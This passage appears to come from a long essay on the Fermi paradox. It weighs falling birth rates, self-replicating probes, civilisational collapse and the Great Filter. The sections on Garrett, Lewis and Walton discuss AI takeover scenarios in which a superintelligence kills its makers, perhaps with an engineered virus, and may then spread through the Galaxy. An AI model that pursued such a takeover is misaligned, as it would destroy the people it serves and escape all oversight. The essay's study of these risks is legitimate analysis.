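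A galaxy that is 80 per cent empty might still leave little opportunity for new minds to arise. In that example, settlers reach an empty system after only about 500,000 years, on average. Intelligence took billions of years to evolve on Earth, so it would have time to appear only where it was already close to emerging, or where settlers left native life alone. The alternative requires lasting gaps, and short-lived settlements that keep replacing one another do not leave them.

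### Falling population

A civilisation might also run out of people. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) notes that the average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, just above the level of about 2.1 that keeps a population stable. He projects a fall to 1.5 by 2100 and a long-term level of about 1.35, at which each generation is 64 per cent as large as the one before. On this projection, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to ten million in 2549 and reaches 10,000 in about the year 3000. If the long-term level were 0.6, the population would reach 10,000 in 2434.

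Dougan thinks the same could happen to any intelligent species. Such a species would have few predators, lose few infants, control its own reproduction and live comfortably enough for children to become a lower priority. Even if it didn't die out, it might be left with too few workers and inventors for interstellar travel.

His projection holds the birth rate constant for centuries and treats humanity as a single group. But if one person in 1,000 belonged to a community that averaged three children per woman and kept its members, that community would grow from ten million to more than 12 billion in 20 generations, or about 600 years. Everyone else would have shrunk to about 1.5 million. Such communities might not keep their members or customs for that long, and Dougan stresses that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling birth rate. But natural selection favours whoever leaves more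 surviving descendants, so a permanent decline would require birth rates to stay low in nearly every group.

### Governments that forbid departure

A government could keep its people at home by banning any launch that might found a colony. A single launch could defeat the ban, so the government would have to control every group able to build a suitable ship or probe, even if its people's wishes changed. Human governments do not last nearly long enough to keep this up. If a government had a 50% chance of surviving each period of 10,000 years, its chance of lasting a million years would be less than one in 10^30.

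Machines could make a regime much more durable by preserving its values in the way Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. The machines might not need to exceed human ability to do this, so permanent political stasis is at least consistent with the alternative. But the regime would also have to keep its machines from improving, and its laws would restrain only its own subjects.

Even a stable regime would eventually face the death of its star. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes a proposal for moving the Earth outwards as the Sun brightens. A large asteroid would pass between Jupiter and the Earth about a million times, once every 6,000 years, and transfer a little of Jupiter's orbital energy to the Earth on each trip. This would not help once the Sun had shrunk to a white dwarf, so survival would require a journey to another star. A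 civilisation that made one such move could still count as localised, but it would have shown that it could make others.

### Expansion without superintelligence

Hart's and Tipler's arguments do not depend on superintelligence, so human-level minds might fill the Galaxy even if nothing more intelligent ever existed. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, thinks self-replicating machines are a near-term technology for humanity and may arrive before practical interstellar propulsion, which he expects within half a century.

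He thinks a probe needs AI capable enough to work in an unknown physical environment, but that its designers should limit its ability to do harm. He considers today's language models unsuitable because they lack direct contact with the physical world, and prefers systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

Ellery's dates are optimistic, since nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself completely from raw rock, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If the technology took 10,000 years to develop instead of 50, a civilisation that lasted a million years would still have ample time. One group with the means could start sending probes without the whole civilisation's agreement, for any of the motives Ellery lists, which include knowledge, early access to resources and advance warning of rivals.

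Human-level settlers or their probes could also prevent other intelligences from arising, by occupying planets and using up matter. They would probably do so less reliably than a superintelligence, because people change their aims over generations and may abandon worlds or protect them. Human designers might also be less able to keep their probes' goals stable.

### Which limits apply to machines

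Falling birth rates would not stop a probe that builds its own successors. Dougan replies that machines will remain tools and will stop working once humans are gone. He infers from the empty sky that machines never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. But a probe does not need to be conscious to copy itself. One already on its way to another star would carry on after its makers had died, unless they had programmed it to stop. A ban on launches would likewise have little effect on probes that have already left.

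Resource limits do apply to machines, but they restrict how many there can be more than how far they can spread. A designer could allow only a few probes per star and still send them everywhere. Probes also need metals, and Ellery expects them to spread to stars that have enough. They might bypass metal-poor regions, although those regions would also have less material for rocky planets where life could evolve.

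For machines, the percolation threshold is a test of reliability. A line of probes dies out if each probe produces fewer than one working successor on average. If each probe sends out ten copies and 8 per cent arrive and go on to copy themselves, the average is 0.8 and the line ends. At 15 per cent, the average is 1.5 and the line can keep spreading. Engineers can raise the average by sending more or better copies, whereas the founders of a human colony cannot ensure that their descendants will want to travel. Machines could also travel further, since they can stay dormant for longer than a human lifetime.

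Dust, radiation and the wear of machinery over thousands of years threaten every traveller. If these hazards make interstellar travel impossible, the first superintelligence would have to stay at home too, and whether intelligence stops near the human level would make no difference to the rest of the Galaxy.

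## How likely are human-level civilisations to destroy themselves?

If civilisations do not stay near home, the alternative holds only if they destroy themselves before they settle permanently elsewhere. Self-destruction can mean three things. A civilisation may go extinct, leaving neither people nor machines that can maintain and copy themselves. It may collapse, losing most of its industry or population but keeping enough survivors to rebuild. Or its own machines may replace it and carry on alone.

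Only extinction that leaves nothing active reliably keeps the region open to later minds. Survivors of a collapse may try again and succeed. Machines that outlive their makers may expand and so close the region, as their makers might have done. After a complete extinction, even the same planet could produce another intelligent species. If humans died out now, the Earth could still support complex life for about 1.1 billion years, roughly twice the time since most major groups of animals appeared.

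*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) points out that even the most advanced civilisations in history have rarely lasted more than a millennium, and suggests that societies with space telescopes may not last any longer. But a civilisation's collapse need not end its people or their technological progress, since millions survived the fall of Rome and their descendants eventually built space telescopes.

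Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated this cycle for ten possible human futures, each lasting 1,000 years. In their model, a civilisation uses up its resources at a steady rate and collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant, recovers part of its resources and starts again. In seven of the ten futures, the civilisation collapsed in all 200 runs.

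In the worst case, a future called Living with the Land, a civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it first collapses after 240 years. Each dormant period lasts a century and restores only 60 units, enough for another 24 years. The civilisation is active for about 38 per cent of the millennium. If this continued for a million years, it would restart about 8,000 times. Twenty-four years may be too short to build a starship, but if each restart had a 1 in 1,000 chance of founding a lasting colony elsewhere, the chance that all of them failed would be about 0.03 per cent.

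Blanco and colleagues chose the values in their model to fit each future scenario rather than basing them on observations. Every collapse in their equations also ends in recovery, so the model cannot be used to estimate how often collapse leads to extinction.

### Why destructive technology might be a common trap

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a general reason to expect disaster. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they need material that is very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with common household materials. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually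 make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing states.

The danger grows as the technology becomes cheaper, because more people can use it. Suppose that each group with the means to destroy a civilisation has a one in a million chance of doing so in any year. If nine governments have the means, the civilisation would last about 110,000 years on average. If a million small groups have the means, the chance of destruction in the first year is 63 per cent.

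Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. His hypothesis could therefore be true of every civilisation in the Galaxy without any of them going extinct. He also says that a civilisation with strong policing and a world government might survive its black balls. Such a civilisation could then expand as a single power.

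Killing everyone is much harder than causing a collapse. Blanco and colleagues cite an estimate that a nuclear war could cause a famine affecting more than five billion people, which would still leave about three billion others. In a 2006 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom judged that existing nuclear stockpiles were probably too small to cause human extinction. He was more worried about future arms races and about new kinds of risk as hard to foresee as the hydrogen bomb was in 1905. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) likewise thinks further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible.

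Several dangers could together destroy almost every civilisation, even if most civilisations would survive any one of them. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) attributes the scarcity of advanced life to the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe. If a civilisation faced 20 separate dangers, with a 70 per cent chance of surviving each, it would have a 0.08 per cent chance of surviving them all. Among 1,000 such civilisations, there would still be a 55 per cent chance that at least one survived.

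All of these dangers matter most while a civilisation lives on one planet. Humans built nuclear weapons 12 years before their first satellite and still have no self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth. Other species might develop these technologies in the same order, since it takes less energy to wreck a planet's cities than to move one city's people and machinery to another planet. Settlements around the same star would offer less protection against a hostile machine intelligence that could travel to them.

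### Garrett's argument about AI

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett thinks AI is the danger civilisations meet in this interval. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, reasons that improving AI depends largely on computation, while settling another planet is limited by energy, materials and biology. He therefore expects superintelligence within a few decades, while a civilisation and its AI still share one planet, and a self-sustaining settlement on another planet only after many decades or even centuries.

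Garrett describes two ways AI could destroy a civilisation. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival powers may put it in charge of weapons, and its rapid decisions could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Later, a superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Settlements on several planets would help, because some could survive and learn from what went wrong on the others.

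From this he concludes that a technical civilisation typically lasts 100 to 200 years. He did not measure this lifetime or derive it from a model of AI. He assumed that the disaster must come before settlement, and then checked whether such a short lifetime fits the failure to detect anyone. For this he used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are transmitting radio signals now. Garrett put the astronomical factors, such as the rate of star formation, at about 0.1 per year. He adopted an optimistic 0.1 for the combined chance that a suitable planet produces life, intelligence and technology. The number of civilisations is then:

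N ≈ 0.01 × L

L is the average lifetime of a civilisation in years. If L is 100 to 200, one or two civilisations exist at a time, and present searches would probably miss them.

This check is weak, because many other lifetimes would pass it. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller than his 0.1. If the true value were one in a million, a lifetime of ten million years would also give about one civilisation. His optimistic values also make it harder to argue that no civilisation lasts. They imply that a new civilisation appears every century, or 100 million over ten billion years at a constant rate. For an even chance that none of them lasts, each could have at most about a one in 144 million chance of lasting.

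A further difficulty is that the virus kills the makers but leaves the superintelligence running. Garrett writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well adapted to space exploration and could spread throughout the Galaxy. His conclusion therefore requires the machines to perish too, which nuclear war would explain better than a successful takeover. Ivliev accepts that the danger is real but still expects quiet probes from any civilisation that achieves AI-run industry.

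### A limit drawn from the silence

Instead of starting with a cause of death, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, asked how long civilisations could last without our having noticed any. They used a shorter form of the Drake equation:

N = N_EH × f × L/L_s

N_EH is the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the Galaxy, f is the fraction that ever produce a technological civilisation, L is how long the civilisation lasts, and L_s is how long the planet can support life. Rahvar and Rouhani set N_EH at a million and L_s at five billion years. They set f at 1, arguing that life starts quickly and evolution tends towards complexity. N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy at any one time, then equals L in years divided by 5,000. Since we have met nobody, they required N to be no more than one, which limits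 the average lifetime to about 5,000 years.

They present this figure as an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, not as a prediction, and it depends heavily on those assumptions. They consider anywhere from 100,000 to ten million habitable planets plausible, which gives limits from 50,000 years down to 500. The value of f matters even more. If only one habitable planet in 1,000 ever produced a technological civilisation, the limit would be five million years.

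Rahvar and Rouhani also calculated how long two civilisations would need to find each other. Two civilisations in a galaxy with a radius of 30,000 light-years would typically be about 21,000 light-years apart. A ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would take some 200,000 years to cover that distance, though radio signals would be much faster. They conclude that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could overlap and still fail to detect one another. This seems to weaken the case for the 5,000-year limit, because if neighbours can coexist unnoticed, N could be more than one even though we have met nobody. The lack of contact better supports a limit of 100,000 years, which also depends on intelligence being common.

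A civilisation may also stop being detectable without dying out. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) argues that a civilisation whose technology advances quickly may soon become undetectable to observers like us. Rahvar and Rouhani's limit would then apply to how long it broadcasts rather than how long it survives.

### Estimates for humanity

The risk of natural extinction is the easiest to estimate because humans have survived natural hazards for at least 200,000 years. Ord (2015), in *Will We Cause Our Own Extinction?*, used the fossil record to put it below 1 per cent per century, and probably below 0.1 per cent. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, cites a 2019 estimate that the yearly risk is below one in 14,000 and likely below one in 87,000. A species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years at a yearly risk of one in 14,000, and about a 10 per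 cent chance at one in 87,000.

Bailey warns that survivors tend to underestimate such risks, since nobody remains to study a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it if it does. The disaster would have happened in only 9 per cent of the histories in which humans are still around.

Technologies invented in the past century have no comparable record, and Ord said in 2015 that it was very difficult to place an upper or lower limit on their risk. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), after reviewing the evidence on each danger, he nevertheless estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within the next century. That term is broader than extinction, and ÓhÉigeartaigh's definition includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. A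 world of people trapped for ever under a bad government could therefore count.

Survey questions differ just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey in May and June 2026 of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the public. Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period, which could still leave more than seven billion people alive. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI. With slow progress, the median estimate for AI was 2 per cent.

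The same institute asked about human extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Superforecasters and specialists made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median specialist put it at 6 per cent.

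*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one question asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The question had three versions, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, which ran the survey. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives a median of 10 per cent for a survey dated December 2024, with a quarter of researchers at 1 per cent or less and a quarter at 25 per cent or more.

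| People asked | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment by AI | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment by AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
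| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

Critics have objected to the wording of the researchers' question, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. For preclusion, the question's main fault is that it combines outcomes with opposite consequences. Other intelligences could still arise in the region if AI kills everyone and then stops working, but an AI that takes permanent control may prevent them from ever doing so. People who quote the result often miss this distinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, described the median view as a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all".

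Other recent surveys use a much lower bar for catastrophe or show even wider disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Svenska Dagbladet survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematicians put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, while others called the risk low and some thought too little was known to make any estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

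These estimates are judgements about one species over a few decades, and we have no sample of civilisations to check them against. Much of the estimated risk comes from rivalry between states and companies, which another species might not have. But the same physical laws apply to other species, so any cheap and devastating weapon that is possible here is possible for them too. The estimates are most useful for showing what the alternative would require if humanity were typical.

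### From one civilisation to thousands

If a civilisation faces a constant yearly risk p of destroying itself, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t and its expected survival is 1/p years. Ord's estimate of one in six per century, treated as a constant risk of self-destruction, gives a yearly risk of about 0.18 per cent and an expected survival of about 550 years. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about one in 83 million. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent by 2100, treated the same way, gives an expected survival of about 7,800 years.

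But a high risk this century does not make eventual extinction certain, because the risk may fall over time. If it started at one in six per century and halved every hundred years, the civilisation would have about a 70 per cent chance of never destroying itself. Better government could lower the risk, as could settlements too far apart for one disaster to reach them all.

A few civilisations may also last far longer than average. Blanco and colleagues cite work by Amedeo Balbi and Claudio Grimaldi, who describe the lifetimes of detectable technology with a power law, in which most lifetimes are short but a few are extremely long. Suppose civilisations follow a similar pattern, in which each lasts at least 100 years and has a 100/t chance of lasting longer than t years. Half of them would be gone within 200 years, as Garrett expects, but one in 2,000 would last more than 200,000 years. That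 would be about 500 out of a million civilisations.

If each of 1,000 civilisations independently has a 1 per cent chance of lasting and expanding, the chance that none does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. The risk needed to stop them all depends on how long each one takes to establish itself permanently around another star. The table gives the risk per century that every civilisation would have to face for there to be an even chance that none succeeds.

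| Time needed for a foothold | Risk per century with 1,000 civilisations | Risk per century with 880,000 civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 91% | 99% |
| 3,000 years | 22% | 37% |

If interstellar travel takes only a few centuries to develop, self-destruction has to be far more likely than almost any expert thinks it is for humanity. If it takes several thousand years, a risk only slightly above Ord's estimate would be enough for 1,000 civilisations, as long as the risk never fell. The alternative is therefore more plausible if interstellar travel is difficult, though it need not be impossible.

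Shared causes of failure make it much more likely that every civilisation fails. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that some trap destroys every civilisation, and that otherwise each has a 2 per cent chance of lasting and expanding. Any one civilisation still has a 1 per cent chance overall. But the chance that none of the 1,000 lasts is now 50 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent if their fates were independent. Adding more civilisations would hardly reduce it, because the trap, if it exists, would destroy them too.

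A black ball is the best candidate for such a trap, since every civilisation that does enough physics or biology could draw it. It would have to destroy all of them, including the careful and well-governed ones, before any became established elsewhere. It would also have to destroy their machines. If the trap were a superintelligence that killed its makers and kept running, 1,000 dead civilisations would leave up to 1,000 superintelligences, any of which could expand.

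## What does the empty sky tell us?

Civilisations that stay at home or destroy themselves would leave the sky looking natural, and so far it does. Astronomers know of no star or galaxy that only an expanding civilisation could explain. That could mean that civilisations rarely expand, or that hardly any exist.

### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson set out nine steps from dead matter to an expansion that visibly changes most of the universe. The first seven are a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity's present stage is the eighth, and the expansion is the ninth. Since nobody in our past seems to have completed the path, at least one step must be much less likely than it looks. Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so unlikely that a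 given piece of dead matter leads to a lasting, expanding civilisation.

Biologists have plausible accounts in which none of the early steps is especially improbable, and technological optimists have a similar account of the last step. Hanson argues that these accounts cannot all be right. If the early steps were easy, many planets reached our stage and something stopped nearly all of them there. If an early step was extremely hard, few planets got this far, and we can infer little from the silence about what happens next. Our prospects are therefore better if more of the filter lies behind us.

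The observable universe contains about 10^22 stars. Suppose that one in a billion produced a civilisation like ours, early enough for us to see what became of it. That would make 10^13 civilisations, and the expected number of visible expansions would be one or less only if each civilisation had at most a one in 10^13 chance of starting one. If only one star in 10^22 produced such a civilisation, the empty sky would put no limit on that chance.

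For this reason, Bostrom (2008) hoped in *Where Are They?* that probes would find no life on Mars. Suppose we give the origin of life a 40 per cent chance of being the filter, later evolution another 40 per cent, and something ahead of us 20 per cent. Microbes that had arisen independently on Mars would rule out the origin of life as the filter, and the chance that it lies ahead of us would rise to 33 per cent. If we found fossils of independently evolved vertebrates, the filter could lie only in the last steps to intelligence or ahead of us. We would learn much less from life that had travelled from one planet to the other, because it would have started only once.

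It is hard to tell from the Earth's history where the filter lies. Bostrom looks for steps that happened only once and took a long time. Complex cells are a good candidate, since they appeared some 1.8 billion years after simple ones and, as far as we know, never evolved again. But if Carter's model of hard steps is right, we can't infer how hard a step was from how long it took. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to open, by trial and error, five locks that would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 0.24 hours on average.

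Hanson thinks that most of the filter probably lies in biological evolution, but he does not rule out a grim future. In his illustration, there are 11 steps with a 1 per cent chance each, so only one star in 10^22 passes them all. One of those steps is for humanity to avoid both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonisation.

A filter ahead of us might also be harmless. If interstellar travel is effectively impossible, even for machines, humanity could have a good chance of surviving but little chance of leaving the solar system. We therefore cannot use the silence to distinguish between the alternative's two proposed barriers, localisation and self-destruction.

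### Could hostile AI be the filter?

Bostrom's list of disasters that might lie ahead includes a superintelligence with destructive goals. In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Gregory Lewis argues that this disaster cannot be the main part of the filter. He developed the argument from Hanson's remark that the disaster cannot be a hostile superintelligence "because that should be visible". An AI that replaces its makers and spreads is itself lasting, expanding life, so it has passed through the filter. If many civilisations had ended this way, we would see their machines spreading, or the machines would already have destroyed us.

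Lewis infers that two common beliefs count against each other. The more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should think that AI is the main threat to civilisations like ours. Someone convinced that AI is the main threat should expect most of the filter to lie behind us.

The empty sky does not show that AI is safe. Lewis allows that intelligent life might be so rare that no other species has faced the danger from AI, and that a species that does face it might have only a one in ten chance of surviving. A friendly superintelligence that expanded would be as visible as a hostile one, so the empty sky is equally strong evidence against both and doesn't change their relative odds. It makes AI look less dangerous only in comparison with disasters that leave nothing behind to expand.

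Stuart Armstrong, who designed the intergalactic probes with Sandberg, similarly argued that a civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before AI. If AI is easy to build, we could have built it already or be about to. He concluded that either the filter is behind us or AI is hard to build.

How hard AI would have to be to build for the wait to filter out most civilisations depends on what else threatens them in the meantime. At Ord's risk of one in six per century, 83 per cent would survive a wait of one century, so that wait would barely act as a filter. Only about one in 83 million would survive a wait of 10,000 years. Rapid progress in AI therefore supports an early filter, provided it continues until machines can build interstellar probes.

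A species might still destroy itself just before it succeeds, for instance in a war over who will control the new machines. To explain the empty sky, though, nearly every species would have to do so within that short period, which seems unlikely. Armstrong's first premise is also open to question. Something surprising must have happened somewhere along the path, and one possibility is that interstellar travel is much harder than it looks.

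### AI that kills its makers and stops

Lewis's conclusion would fail if AI typically killed its makers and then never left their planet. It might have a goal it could complete there, or depend on power stations and factories that it could not run alone. In the nuclear war that Garrett fears, AI would destroy the machines along with the people.

Craig Walton, an Earth scientist, finds most versions of this contrived. Rees and Livio suggest that thinking machines need not be expansionist. Walton replies in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that an AI aggressive enough to eradicate its makers is unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. In his view, either the arrival of such AI destroys the machines too, or humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to get this far. He prefers the second explanation, which he calls "Rare AI", because researchers keep finding reasons to think that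 the Earth is unusual.

Walton supports his objection with an evolutionary argument. Copies of an AI in different parts of the Galaxy would diverge, because messages between them would take thousands of years and each copy would have to adapt to local materials. Natural selection would then act on the differences. But this argument starts with copies that are already spreading, so it cannot show that an AI on one planet would begin to spread.

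Walton has better support from the motives an AI might have for killing its makers. An AI that kills them because they might interfere with it has the same reason to worry about rivals around other stars, unlike one that kills them for some brief, local purpose. An AI of the second kind is easy to imagine, but lethal AI could be the filter only if nearly all such AIs were of that kind. If 100 civilisations had each built a lethal AI, and each AI independently had a 95 per cent chance of staying put, the chance that all of them did would be 0.6 per cent.

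The coincidence would be less remarkable if the AIs shared a flaw. A commenter on Walton's post imagines AI that learns enough from its makers to destroy them, but still makes errors in unfamiliar situations and later destroys itself. If most civilisations first build AI of this kind, the filter could stop them all at the same stage. The commenter calls this pure speculation, and the explanation also requires that no civilisation builds a more reliable machine first.

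### Why a fast front gives little warning

Lewis's argument needs us to be able to see a hostile AI before it reaches us. If a civilisation starts expanding at a distance d and a speed v, its light takes d/c years to arrive and its front takes d/v. The warning time is the difference:

warning = d/v − d/c

If we ignore cosmic expansion, a front that starts a billion light-years away and moves at half the speed of light arrives a billion years after we could first see it. At 90 per cent of light speed, the warning shrinks to 111 million years, and at 99 per cent to about 10 million. Ten million years would be ample time for astronomers to notice the front, but it is only the last 1 per cent of the front's billion-year journey, so we would be lucky to be looking then.

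By the same geometry, how much we should expect to see depends on how fast the fronts move. If civilisations started to expand t years ago at speed v, light has reached us from those within a distance ct, and fronts have reached us from those within vt. The share of visible fronts that have not yet arrived is therefore 1 − (v/c)³, which is 87.5 per cent at 0.5c but only 3 per cent at 0.99c.

In Kipping's model, half of space is full when an average of 0.69 fronts have reached each galaxy. Observers in an untouched galaxy should then be able to see, on average, another 0.69 × (c³/v³ − 1) fronts approaching. If the fronts move at half the speed of light, that is nearly five, and the chance of seeing at least one is over 99 per cent. At 99 per cent of light speed, the average is 0.02 and the chance is about 2 per cent. These figures are for fronts that immediately and visibly alter what they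 pass, and any delay would lower them.

An empty sky is strong evidence against slow, conspicuous, large-scale expansion, but weak evidence against fast expansion. Hanson's data point is narrower than "empty sky" suggests, since it excludes only expansion fronts that could have reached us by a million years ago.

### What the searches have found

A civilisation that collects starlight must also release that energy, or its machines would keep heating up. Wright and colleagues expected most of the energy to leave as mid-infrared radiation, which a suitable telescope could distinguish from the light of ordinary stars. They named their search Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies, or G-HAT.

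In the third paper of the series, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) used images from WISE, an infrared space telescope, to survey about 100,000 galaxies, roughly a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind. They found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. In 50 galaxies, the infrared glow was bright enough for a civilisation to be converting more than 50 per cent. Dust around newly formed stars glows in the same way, so the glow does not make these galaxies likely candidates.

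If the sample is representative, finding none in 100,000 gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 has changed so completely. The survey covered only galaxies near enough to appear as more than points, and left out the band of sky around the Milky Way's disc. Neighbouring galaxies are also not independent tests, because a civilisation that crossed between galaxies would fill whole neighbourhoods. The result shows that no such neighbourhood is close to us, but it is weaker evidence about distant ones.

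*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched the Milky Way for Dyson spheres, structures that surround a star and capture some of its light. Among about five million stars, it found a small number, all red dwarfs, with unexplained infrared light that made up roughly 7 to 17 per cent of each star's total output. The stars showed no obvious signs of youth, which made leftover dust from planet formation a less likely explanation.

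Other astronomers suspected that distant galaxies lay almost directly behind the stars. WISE's longer-wavelength images have a resolution of 6 to 12 arcseconds, which is too coarse to separate two objects that close together. Radio emission near several candidates supported the suspicion, because red dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves. Small shifts in the apparent position of most candidates at longer wavelengths also supported it.

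Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, used the James Webb Space Telescope to show that the extra infrared light from two of the stars comes from dusty galaxies, each about one arcsecond from its star. Such alignments are rare, but a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance should happen about five times among five million stars. The other candidates still need images this sharp, although the radio and position data point to background galaxies for many of them.

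Radio telescopes can test for a different kind of civilisation, one that fills its galaxy with transmitters. In *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, Lacki (2025) counted radio sources of different brightness to find how many could be artificial. He also used galaxies lying behind the targets of earlier searches. He concluded that fewer than one galaxy per 10^17 stars, or about one in a million large galaxies, has broadcasts on the scale of a whole galaxy's energy supply. His framework assumes no significant migration between galaxies, so it does not model the kind of expansion that preclusion requires.

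| Search | What it could reveal | What it found | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-HAT, about 100,000 galaxies | Civilisations that turn most of a galaxy's starlight into warm waste heat | None above 85% of the starlight | Civilisations that use much less energy, or shed it at very low temperatures |
| Hephaistos, about 5 million stars | Structures that capture a noticeable share of one star's light | No confirmed structure; two candidates are background galaxies | Thin swarms, small bases, and almost all of the Galaxy's stars |
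| Lacki's radio limits | Galaxies full of powerful transmitters | Fewer than one in a million large galaxies | Civilisations that do not broadcast, or do so faintly |

All three searches would miss the kind of quiet expansion that Ivliev describes. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) consider Hart and Tipler's conclusion flawed because people have barely begun to search for probes or traces of past visits. If a civilisation visited Earth more than about four million years ago, we would be unlikely to find anything it left.

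This objection is weaker for settlers who use up everything they reach. As Hanson points out, we would know if anyone had taken Jupiter apart or rebuilt most of the asteroid belt, but we could miss a small colony in the belt. So the evidence is strongest against the kind of expansion that would most reliably prevent new minds from arising.

### Perhaps there is nobody to see

The simplest explanation for the empty sky is that we are alone. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that this should never have seemed unlikely. The paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses in the Drake equation and treating the result as what we should expect to find. Suppose we think the chance of a habitable planet producing a civilisation is equally likely to be one in ten or one in 10^30. With ten billion such planets, the average prediction is 500 million civilisations,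 yet there is a 50 per cent chance that there are none.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore gave each factor a range, drew a random value from each range, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. For most factors, they treated every power of ten within the range as equally likely.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed in the Galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
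| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of habitable planets where life arises | Almost 0 to 1 |
| Share of those where intelligence appears | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Before taking the silence into account, the result was a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These chances are high mostly because nobody knows how likely life is to arise, and one standard deviation in the assumed rate spans about 22 powers of ten. If life always arose, the middle values of the other ranges would give about 3,200 civilisations in the Galaxy at a time. A narrower range for the rate, centred on life arising easily, would make it much less likely that we are alone.

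On this account, the silence need not make us pessimistic about our own survival. Suppose we start with a 40 per cent chance of being alone, and that a universe full of civilisations would look silent only one time in ten. Seeing nothing raises the chance that we are alone from 40 to 87 per cent. The chance that others exist but something stops them all from being visible rises only from 6 to 13 per cent.

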